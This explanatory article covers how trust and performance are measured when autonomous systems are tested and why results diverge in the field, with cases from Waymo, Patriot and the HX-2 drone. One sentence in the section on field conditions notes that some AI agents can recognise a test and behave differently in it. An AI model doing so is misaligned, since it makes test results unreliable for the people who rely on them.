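# Trust metrics in testing and the performance of autonomous systems in the field

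## Trust, trustworthiness and the three gaps between test and field

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and often a memory. Before a company or an army deploys such a system, someone tests it in a laboratory, a simulator or a trial with a limited number of users. The test records how often the system did its job, and often also measures how much its users came to trust it. Both performance and trust matter for acceptance. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that people will trust a system to act safely only if it is safe and they can see that it is.

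Buyers and users want to know how a system will perform in the field, meaning ordinary use after the trial has ended. Trial results are only forecasts of this, and such forecasts sometimes fail badly. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinics, they raised costs without finding more cancers, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation that Tate passes on is the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently because they know they are part of an experiment. If that is right, the software may have been no worse in the clinic than in the laboratory, but doctors used it differently. Forecasts of trust can fail too. Drawing on interviews with people who work on military systems, *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and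 Leonard, 2024) warns that a system may do well on its trust metrics in a controlled setting and not inspire the same trust outside it.

### Trust and reliance

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) counts more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature. One of the most widely used comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be another human being or a machine that acts on the person's behalf. The vulnerability condition matters for testing. A volunteer who watches a robot deliver an empty box has nothing to lose if the box goes astray, so the volunteer can report trust only in a weak sense.

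Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention, and some define it as the act of doing so. Lee and See prefer to call it an attitude, drawing on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour in this model. It is what the person does with the system, such as leaving it in charge, following its advice, overriding it or switching it off.

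Trust and reliance do not always go together. A driver may trust a satnav completely and still leave it off on the way to work because typing in the address is not worth the bother. People may also rely on a system they do not trust. Razin and Alexander note that an operator swamped with information may leave a system in charge for lack of capacity to do anything else. A tester who logs only reliance would wrongly count the driver as distrustful and the operator as trusting.

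### Trustworthiness and calibration

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats trust as a feature of the person that varies with many factors, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Its account of trustworthiness puts effective performance first, followed by safety, security, reliability and some less obvious properties, such as the ability to report problems that the system cannot handle.

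Tate's definition is shorter but more demanding on one point. Under it, a system is trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does what it should and avoids doing undesirable things. The people who are meant to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails that last condition however good its software is, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in. Trustworthiness therefore depends on the users as well as the machine. Razin and Alexander stress that it also depends on the user's goals, the environment and the level of risk. The same delivery robot might be trustworthy on a flat campus and untrustworthy on an icy hill.

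Calibration is the match between a person's trust and how well the system performs. Someone whose trust exceeds the system's capabilities overtrusts it, like a driver who follows the satnav down a road that is clearly closed. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is the opposite error. A driver undertrusts the satnav when he ignores a good detour because of one wrong turn years ago. Paper-mill operators made the same error when they rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit.

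More trust is therefore not always better. Razin and Alexander argue that vendors have an interest in maximizing trust, while testers should try to find out whether the system deserves it.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

Engineers check a system through verification, which gathers evidence that it meets a stated requirement, and validation, which checks that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve users' needs. Suppose a delivery robot's specification requires it to climb a 10-centimetre kerb. Measuring whether it can is verification. Discovering that the kerbs on customers' streets are 15 centimetres high, so that a robot that passed verification is useless there, is validation. To validate a finished product, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) ask whether it satisfies the customer's needs when representative operators run it in a representative environment,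 a question that bears directly on the gap between test and field.

Developmental tests are run while a system is still being developed, mostly to check whether it meets its specifications and to find where it breaks. In operational tests, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions to show whether it is effective and suitable for the job. Developmental tests correspond roughly to verification, and operational tests to validation. Good results in developmental tests do not guarantee good results in operational ones. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, cautions that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

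At least in the US military, operational tests are also the stage at which official procedure considers users' trust. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform. They must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". A crew with complete but misplaced confidence would seem to meet this second requirement, and only the requirement about prediction comes close to measuring calibration. The manual's procedures also focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and exclude generative AI until test methods for it mature, so they do not cover most AI agents.

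### The three gaps

With these terms in place, three quantities describe what can go wrong between a test and the field.

- The performance gap is the system's success rate in the test minus its success rate in the field.
- The trust gap is users' trust in the test minus users' trust in the field.
- The calibration gap is users' trust minus the system's performance in the same setting, with both expressed as success rates. A positive number means overtrust and a negative one undertrust.

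In a constructed example, a delivery robot completes 96% of its runs in the test and 85% in the field, over enough runs that chance can be ignored. Its operators expect it to succeed 95% of the time after the test, but only 70% after a month of real use. The performance gap is 96 − 85 = 11 points, and the trust gap is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The calibration gap was 95 − 96 = −1 point in the test, which is nearly perfect, but it is 70 − 85 = −15 points in the field. The robot performs worse in the field than in the test, and its operators now underestimate it. They will probably send staff to carry parcels that the robot would have delivered.

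The three numbers hang together by simple algebra:

field calibration gap = test calibration gap + performance gap − trust gap

For the robot, −1 + 11 − 25 = −15. Trust should fall when performance falls, so a trust gap is not a fault in itself. If the operators' expectation had dropped by 11 points, to 84%, their calibration would have been exactly as good as in the test.

#### Why operators must predict a success rate

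The calibration gap can be calculated by subtraction only if trust and performance are measured in the same unit. The tester therefore has to ask the operators to predict how many of the next hundred deliveries the robot will complete without help, and then count successes in the log of actual runs by the same rule the operators used. If the operators regard a parcel left at the neighbour's door as a failure but it is logged as a delivery, the two percentages measure different things.

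A trust questionnaire does not measure the success rate that operators expect. An average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale is 80% of the maximum, but operators who give that score do not necessarily expect 80% of deliveries to succeed. Another group could give the same score while expecting 95%. Many questionnaires also cover more than success. Razin and Alexander distinguish trust in a system's competence from trust that it will respect norms and trust that it supports the user's goals. An operator might give the robot a lower score because it crowds pedestrians off the pavement, while still expecting every parcel to arrive. Asking the same questions in the test and in the field can still show whether trust has dropped, but the tester cannot compare the score with a success rate and call the difference overtrust or undertrust.

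In Lee and See's chain, an expected success rate is a belief, and trust is the attitude that rests on such beliefs. A person's prediction therefore stands in for only the part of trust that concerns performance. That limitation seems acceptable, because the prediction can be compared with an observed success rate. The prediction comes close to being trust itself under an older definition that Lee and See quote from the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, which ties trust to the "subjective probability" a person assigns to future events.

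#### What a single average conceals

Lee and See use two more terms to describe how trust can fail to track a system. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how much a person's trust depends on the particular function or moment rather than on the system as a whole.

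Poor specificity can make the calibration gap misleading. Suppose that 80% of the robot's field runs take place in dry weather, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 20% in rain, where it succeeds 65% of the time. The average is still 85%. An operator who expects 70% whatever the weather undertrusts the robot by 20 points when it is dry and overtrusts it by 5 points when it rains. The overall gap of −15 points is correct, but it masks the overtrust in rain, when the robot is most likely to fail. To detect this, a tester has to ask for a separate prediction for each condition.

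#### Why one gap does not predict the other

Under these definitions, performance and trust do not have to change together. The table keeps the robot's test results fixed, at 96% success with 95% expected, and varies what happens after the test.

| In the field | Actual success | Expected success | Performance gap | Trust gap | Calibration gap in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance falls, trust falls further | 85% | 70% | 11 | 25 | −15 |
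| Performance holds, trust falls | 96% | 70% | 0 | 25 | −26 |
| Performance falls, trust holds | 85% | 95% | 11 | 0 | +10 |
| Both fall equally | 85% | 84% | 11 | 11 | −1 |

The second row could arise even when operators watch a robot succeed 96 times in a hundred. Razin and Alexander describe how a system may do something well, at 93% accuracy in their illustration, and still lose its operators' trust because it is not doing what they thought it was doing or what they need. A robot that reliably brings parcels to the kerb will disappoint people who expected them at the door, yet the developer would find nothing wrong in the log. These examples are hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible.

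There is some evidence for the third row, but it is ambiguous. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people let robots guide them out of buildings in simulated but believable emergencies, after seeing the robots make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death. They present this as trust that persists despite obviously untrustworthy behaviour. But they also report that people under stress may follow a robot that they neither trust nor believe to be competent. The experiments therefore show that people still relied on the robots after the errors, but it is harder to tell whether they still trusted them. It would have helped to ask people, before the alarm went off, to predict the robot's success rate.

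The Patriot air and missile defence system is a grimmer case from actual operations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Razin and Alexander, the US Army's tests against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features absent from the tests. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but did not, because their training had taught them to trust the system when it reported something unusual. Many other factors contributed, and Razin and Alexander give no figure for the crews' trust, so this case can't go in the table. It still shows operators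 continuing to trust a system when it met aircraft that its tests had not prepared it for.

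## How trust is measured during a test

Testers can ask users how far they trust a system, watch what they do with it, or record signals such as gaze and heart rate. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and questionnaires come closest to measuring it. Logs of behaviour measure reliance. Bodily signals mostly reflect attention and stress, so the tester has to infer trust from them. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports that questionnaires are much more common than bodily measures, and researchers can easily adapt questionnaires to a new system.

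### Questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. After working with a system, users rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), the first five statements express distrust, the next six express trust, and the last is about familiarity. To get a single score, the tester reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, then adds up or averages all twelve.

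The Trust of Automated Systems Test (Wojton et al., 2020) has nine items covering how well users think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. Separating the two is useful to a tester because a crew that rates performance high and understanding low may be trusting the system because of a few good runs. But users rate their own understanding, and they can be confident about the system's limits and still be wrong. It would be sensible to also have them predict what the system will do in a few specific cases.

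Both questionnaires give an overall verdict, usually at the end of a session. A driver may trust a car on an empty motorway and not at a foggy junction, and an overall score hides the difference. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, by Holthausen and colleagues, therefore has six statements about one situation that the driver has just experienced. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used statements that ran roughly as follows:

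- I trust the automation in this situation.
- I would have performed better than the AV in this situation.
- The AV is coping well enough here that I could turn to something else.
- The situation was risky.
- The AV made an unsafe judgment in this situation.
- The AV reacted appropriately to the environment.

Each time people fill in a questionnaire, it interrupts their work and may change how they go on to use the system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes a three-item version of the Jian checklist for repeated use, in which people rate their confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. Hartzler and colleagues had drone operators rate their trust numerically and let them update the rating at any time during a mission.

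### What the scores mean

The evidence behind the Jian checklist is weaker than its popularity suggests. Its developers had people rate how closely various words were related to trust or distrust, then grouped the words based on those ratings. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction (2025) note that the developers did not report how they turned the words into the checklist's statements, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested those statements.

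The wording and order of the statements may also inflate the score. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original form is skewed towards positive ratings, and that researchers had used it unaltered in at least 100 reports. Order may contribute to this bias, because the five distrust statements always come first. Wording may also contribute. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) cites research in which negatively worded trust items may have drawn more variable answers than positive ones. A constant upward bias has little effect on the trust gap, because it cancels out when the tester subtracts the field score from the test score. It matters more when someone treats a pass mark, such as 5 out of 7, as a sign that users trust the system.

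Researchers also disagree about whether the checklist measures one thing. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. Wright and colleagues pooled 503 completed checklists from 91 people in six experiments and found two factors with a correlation of 0.56. The distrust statements formed one factor, and the remaining seven statements formed the other. The familiarity statement fitted poorly, and some of the trust statements were so highly correlated that they were largely redundant.

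Operators who feel quite differently about a robot can get similar overall scores. Suppose one operator gives every statement a 4, while another gives every statement a 6 because she finds the robot dependable but is also wary of it. The first scores 4.0 and the second about 4.3. Someone who ticks 6 for every statement without reading also scores about 4.3. Wright and colleagues discarded checklists with identical answers throughout. They recommend that researchers report trust and distrust separately. In all four trials of one experiment with 20 people, the trust items were related to how many errors participants thought the system made, but the distrust items were related to it in only one trial.

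Whether trust and distrust are two separate attitudes is still unsettled. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors, but acknowledges that they could be an artefact of the reverse-scored items. On the standard form, the five distrust statements are the only negatively worded ones and come first, so an analysis of the answers cannot easily separate distrust from the effects of wording or position. A tester can report both subscores without resolving this question.

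The checklist did better on sensitivity in the same 2025 validation. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that performed well or badly, or that treated its users fairly or unfairly. Average trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Scores on the three-item version also differed between the fair and unfair systems, even though none of its items mentions fairness. However, participants only read about the systems and did not use them. The studies show that the checklist can detect large, clearly described differences in trustworthiness, but testers often care about small differences, which are harder to detect.

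Many researchers don't use a validated questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues (2025), in a validation study of trust questionnaires for AI, observe that single questions and home-made questionnaires usually lack quality assurance and often appear in only one study, which makes results hard to compare. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the validated Jian checklist, warns that changing the checklist's components can undermine its validation. For example, if a team drops the distrust statements between the trial and the field, that edit alone could produce a gap in measured trust.

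### Overrides, agreement and time in autonomous mode

Behavioural measures avoid these wording problems, and the system can often log them without disturbing anyone. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), the US Army's aeromedical laboratory lists five such measures that it rates highly for aviation. They correspond roughly to the rows of this table, which adds other reasons why a figure might change.

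| What the tester logs | How it becomes a score | What can change it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Number of times users take manual control, per hour or per run | Users want practice, or a rule requires them to step in |
| Agreement with advice | Share of recommendations that users follow | Users had already reached the same answer |
| Delegation | Share of tasks that users hand over without a prompt | The task is tedious or hard to do by hand |
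| Time in autonomous mode | Share of the session with the automation on | Users are too busy to switch it off |
| Response time | Seconds between an alert and the user's action | Users are tired or occupied elsewhere |

Agreement is the hardest measure to interpret. If an operator would have chosen the northern route anyway, following advice to go north is not evidence of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring a switch rate. People give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the switch rate is how often those who disagreed with the AI change to its answer. If the correct answers are known, the tester can also count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice, which comes much closer to measuring calibration than the agreement rate alone. However, operators in the field seldom commit to an answer before seeing the system's, and having to do so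 in a test may make them more independent than usual.

Measuring trust in an alarm also takes more than one agreement rate, because an operator can agree with an alarm by acting on it or agree with silence by carrying on. Patton (2023) explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that false alarms make operators less likely to act on an alarm, while missed events make them less likely to rely on silence. If a tester averages the two rates, operators who have begun to ignore the alarm can still appear to rely on the system, because they agree with it during the long stretches when nothing happens.

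### Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance

Eye trackers record where operators look, many times a second. The tester then calculates how often or how long they look at the automated task or the raw data behind it. The usual assumption is that people check a system less when they trust it more. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found this pattern for trust in the system's performance, but not for trust in its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers meant it to do). In one study of 35 people that Patton reviews, the correlations between trust and monitoring were only about −0.25. People also look at a display because it moves or because procedure requires it, and they may stop looking when another task needs their full attention.

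Heart rate and skin conductance are even harder to connect with trust. Electrodes detect each heartbeat, and software calculates the heart rate and its variability. A sensor on the skin measures the slight rise in conductance when a person sweats. Testers usually compare these values with a resting baseline. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their analysis of trust because the suitable ones all reflect arousal, which they consider a better sign of stress than of trust. A pilot's heart may race because she doubts the autopilot or because the weather is bad, and a pilot who stays calm may trust the autopilot or may be bored.

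Hartzler and colleagues add that the equipment is costly and obtrusive, although they see promise in these methods. The main advantage of the methods is that they run continuously. A tester could use a sudden change in the readings to pick which moment of a flight to ask the pilot about afterwards, even if the change can't serve as a trust score.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

People's stated trust in a system is only weakly related to how much they rely on it, so it matters which one a tester measures. Patton collected published correlations between trust questionnaires and what she calls dependence, which means switching the automation on or going along with it. The weighted average was 0.15, so stated trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence (0.15 squared). Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the 0.71 came from a study of six people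 that also produced a correlation of −0.16.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also reports a low average correlation between the two. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A developer who fixes a fault and sees trust scores rise should therefore expect a smaller change in how much people use the system.

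The results for intentions look very different. In the 2025 studies with written descriptions, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the application. But participants reported their trust and their intentions in one sitting, about an application they had never used. The validation paper notes the lack of data on actual behaviour.

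Ranes and colleagues tested the link with professional users. Seventeen Army aviators each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, handling four tasks at once. Automation was available for every task and was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. The aviators filled in the Jian checklist after each trial. Their scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, whether they handed over tasks unprompted, or whether they followed prompts to engage it. The kind of task mattered much more. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, but communications in only 25 of 68. They were also more likely to follow prompts when their workload was high. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but its results fit the low average in Patton's review.

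Interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest that the mismatch between trust and reliance extends to language models. Students were sceptical of AI answers, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on AI heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. The proposed explanation is that social factors make AI easier to turn to. A trust questionnaire alone would make these students appear to be cautious users, even though usage logs would show heavy use.

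Questionnaires may still be useful. Patton's correlations compare different people, who may give different ratings for the same level of trust, but each person could rely on the system more when their own trust rises. Chancey and Handley propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust affects dependence only when the operator has a salient choice and depending on the system carries some risk. Many laboratory tasks offer little of either, so one would expect low correlations in them.

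The timing of questionnaires may matter too, because most come after the session, when trust may have changed since the behaviour took place. In the study by Hartzler and colleagues, 28 people supervised four or eight simulated drones searching for tornado survivors. The software suggested flight paths, switching between good and poor suggestions every three minutes without warning. Participants could check, accept or reject each suggestion, and could update a rating of their trust during the mission. Behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when they reported high trust on this rating. This was one small simulator study, run by the measure's developers as a pilot, but it suggests that part of the mismatch in other studies comes from asking about trust too late.

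### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Ayoub and colleagues measured both in an experiment on conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when it reaches its limits. They showed computer-generated videos over Zoom to 42 university students with US driving licences. Half the students began each session with ten videos in which the car handled everything safely, which was meant to make them overtrust it. The other half began with ten failures. All the students then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each student saw all three accuracy levels, in sessions two days apart.

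Every video paused before the car reacted to the situation, and the students said whether they wanted to take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. They also filled in the six-item situational scale, once after the first ten videos and then after each of the other 20.

The ratings followed accuracy, differing significantly between all three levels. Whether a student had started with successes or failures made no significant difference overall. Among students who had just watched ten failures, ratings rose almost at once from below 2 on the seven-point scale to between 3.3 and 3.9. They took until about the fourth video to settle, compared with about the second for students who had started with successes.

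The behavioural measures showed the opposite pattern. Ayoub and colleagues calculated an agreement fraction, the share of videos in which a student's first answer matched what the car did, and a switch fraction, the share in which the student then changed the answer. Accuracy had no significant effect on either (p = 0.61 and p = 0.16), but the starting videos affected both. Students who began with successes agreed with the car more often, and those who began with failures switched more often. Ayoub and colleagues regard the two kinds of measure as complementary. They suggest that the difference could come from the low realism of the videos, from measuring behaviour during each scene and trust after it, or from habits of relying on the car or on oneself that are hard to change.

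There are simpler explanations for part of the result. The students rated each scene after seeing how it ended, and their ratings dropped sharply after a failure and recovered after the next success. If a student always gave 5 after a success and 2 after a crash, the averages for the three accuracy levels would be 4.85, 4.4 and 4.1. These averages would rise with accuracy even if the student had learned nothing about how the car will do next time.

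The agreement fraction is also a flawed measure of trust, because the study's formula counts a student who wants to take over just before the car crashes as agreeing with it. Someone who never takes over would agree with the car 95% of the time at the highest accuracy and 70% at the lowest. Someone who spots every failure in advance would agree 100% of the time at every level, even without trusting the car at all. Students could feasibly spot failures because they happened only in bad weather, although three of the safe scenes had bad weather too. The agreement fraction could therefore stay flat even if students asked to take over more often when the car failed more often. Reporting how often they asked to take over, separately for scenes the car could and could not handle, would have been more informative.

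The effect of the starting videos is harder to explain away, because students in both groups saw the same mix of successes and failures afterwards. A tester who looked only at the average rating would have concluded that ten bad runs had no effect. Two of the six items, on trusting the automation and on unsafe judgement, did show an effect, so averaging the items also hid some of it.

When ratings and behaviour disagree in a trial, the tester should first check that they refer to the same moment and that each measures what its name suggests. If the disagreement remains, averaging the two would hide it. Behaviour better predicts whether people will leave the system on, provided that the workload, the risk and their freedom to choose resemble those in the field. Ratings and interviews are more useful for finding out why. Neither measures the calibration gap, so the tester also needs to ask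 users to predict the system's success rate before they see the outcome.

### A questionnaire for soldiers

Another problem for military testers is that the standard questionnaires were not designed for weapons. In 2023 the US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop methods for showing that AI systems are trustworthy and for measuring whether people's trust in them is calibrated. Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* states that no established standards for measuring calibrated trust existed at the time. The Army's armaments laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the work on AI-enabled weapons.

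Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that general questionnaires are too broad to measure soldiers' trust in autonomous systems. Developers validated these questionnaires mainly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little operational experience. Battle adds stress, and a mistake by an armed system can kill people on the user's own side. An item such as "The system is reliable" does not distinguish a drone that sometimes fails to take off from one that sometimes attacks friendly troops. These objections are reasonable, but the paper does not report a comparison in which general questionnaires predicted soldiers' behaviour worse than a specialised one.

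The laboratory wrote a questionnaire, with advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, on which soldiers say whether they would prefer the AI or a human "battle buddy", and why. It covers staying concealed, not firing on friendly troops, providing covering fire, protecting a flank and carrying out orders to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answer with five-point ratings, true-or-false choices and short written replies. The laboratory also continued to use standard questionnaires.

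Mezzacappa and colleagues gathered data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame and a virtual environment to mock battles and live fire. The systems included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying weapons. At the mock battles, soldiers answered questions before training, after training, after missions with their platoon and again after missions with the larger company, so the researchers could track changes in trust. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, which the researchers call "an important data point" on trust in the system.

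Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. When they analysed the answers from three of the events, they found four factors. One was whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another was whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third was how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. The researchers plan to revise the questionnaire.

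Until they do, answers to individual questions, such as whether a soldier would let the robot cover a flank, are probably more useful than any total score. The laboratory also has audio and body-camera recordings of soldiers planning, fighting and reviewing their missions with these systems. Those recordings could show whether the soldiers who said they preferred the robot actually sent it forward, but the researchers were still analysing them in 2025.

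## Field conditions that the test did not contain

Questionnaires and override logs record how people respond to a system under the conditions that testers arranged. The same system may perform worse in the field for at least four reasons. It may meet conditions that were rare or absent in the test. Opponents may jam it, deceive it or learn how to defeat it. Other people and machines may react to it in ways that nobody rehearsed. Its requirements may be incomplete, in which case it can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. All four reasons apply to AI agents too, and some agents can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

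### Rare conditions and the operational design domain

A trial can easily miss a condition that a large fleet will meet every day. Suppose one delivery run in 2,000 takes a robot to a flooded street. If floods affected runs independently, the chance that a trial of 500 runs contained no flooded street would be (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. A fleet making 10,000 runs a day would meet five a day on average. Real floods cluster in time, so a trial in a dry month will probably miss them, and the fleet may then meet dozens on one wet afternoon.

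Makers respond by limiting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they say it should work. For a car, the domain usually specifies types of road, a geographic area, a range of speeds, and limits on weather and time of day. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most self-driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully drawn domain, because specifying the right behaviour would otherwise be too hard. The maker can then concentrate its tests on conditions inside the domain.

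This works only if the system, or the staff supervising it, notices when it reaches the edge of the domain. The system must then do something safe, such as pulling over or handing control to a person. The edge can be hard to define, as it is for a drone that delivers parcels in a city and meets shifting winds and other drones. Abeywickrama and colleagues list as an open problem what such a drone should do beyond the limits of its training.

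On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, so the fault was in its response to the water rather than in its detection.

The same day, Waymo restricted its operations at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall, which covered up to 3,791 driving systems according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy at that point.

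Narrowing the domain is quick because the car needs no new abilities, but someone has to predict where the water will be. Waymo suspended service in San Francisco that November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The April recall concerned higher-speed roads, so it may have done little to help on these streets.

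A regulator can also change the domain in which a system may operate. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had just entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that these incidents occurred despite restrictions and fixes that followed similar ones in May. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was the second in the state that year, according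 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo tests in stages before it expands, first on closed courses and then on public roads. But "freeway" is too broad a boundary, because road work changes how a vehicle must drive there. The repeated incursions show that the system still had a fault after the May fixes. They also suggest that Waymo's tests of those fixes included too few kinds of construction zone, but the public reports do not describe the tests.

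### Opponents who jam, deceive and adapt

A drone's success rate in a trial without an opponent is a poor forecast of its success rate against one, however many flights the trial included. Bad weather hits a drone at random, but an opponent looks for the conditions in which it fails. A weakness that shows up by chance in one flight in a thousand makes 0.1% of missions fail, but an opponent who learns how to trigger it could make most of them fail.

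In Ukraine, much of this contest takes place by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses. The noise can drown out the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position, or the link that carries its video and the operator's commands. In spoofing, the opponent transmits false satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates its position.

Software that lets a drone fly without these signals is an obvious defence, but the drone has to carry the computer that runs it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, predicts that the most capable AI models will probably have to run on computers outside the drone, connected by links that an enemy can jam. Smaller models fit on board but can do less. A drone could therefore be more capable in a demonstration with a good connection than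 at the front.

#### The HX-2

The German defence company Helsing says its HX-2, a drone that attacks by flying into its target, hit close to 100% of the time in military trials in Germany, the UK and Kenya. In Ukraine it hit five times out of 14, or 36%, according to a Ukrainian document described by the newspaper Die Welt. Both figures appear in Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*.

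Together, they imply a performance gap of roughly 64 points between the test and the field. With only fourteen attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the field rate is wide, from about 16% to 61%, but chance alone can't explain a fall from nearly 100%.

Russian jamming may not be the main explanation either. Die Welt found that the causes were mostly unrelated to Russian air defences and included unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres. Unstable video can be a symptom of jamming, though. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* notes that unnamed Ukrainian sources had told Bloomberg that the drone was vulnerable to electronic warfare.

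Only 25% of drones could launch in one Ukrainian regiment's front-line tests, according to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 that was seen by Bloomberg and described by Kyiv Post. Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult. The hit rate depends on whether testers count a failed launch as a miss. If 25% of drones took off and 36% of those hit, only 9 in 100 would succeed. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different documents and may not describe the same flights.

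The presentation also stated that the drones Helsing delivered lacked the components for three AI functions: mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance, and visual target acquisition. If the drones in the earlier trials had those components, their absence would account for part of the gap between the two hit rates, and field conditions would not explain all of it.

Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high rate of failed launches, and said it did not know of the presentation. It expected the drone's test performance to carry over to the battlefield, even under electronic warfare. It said one unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after recent front-line tests. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the presentation.

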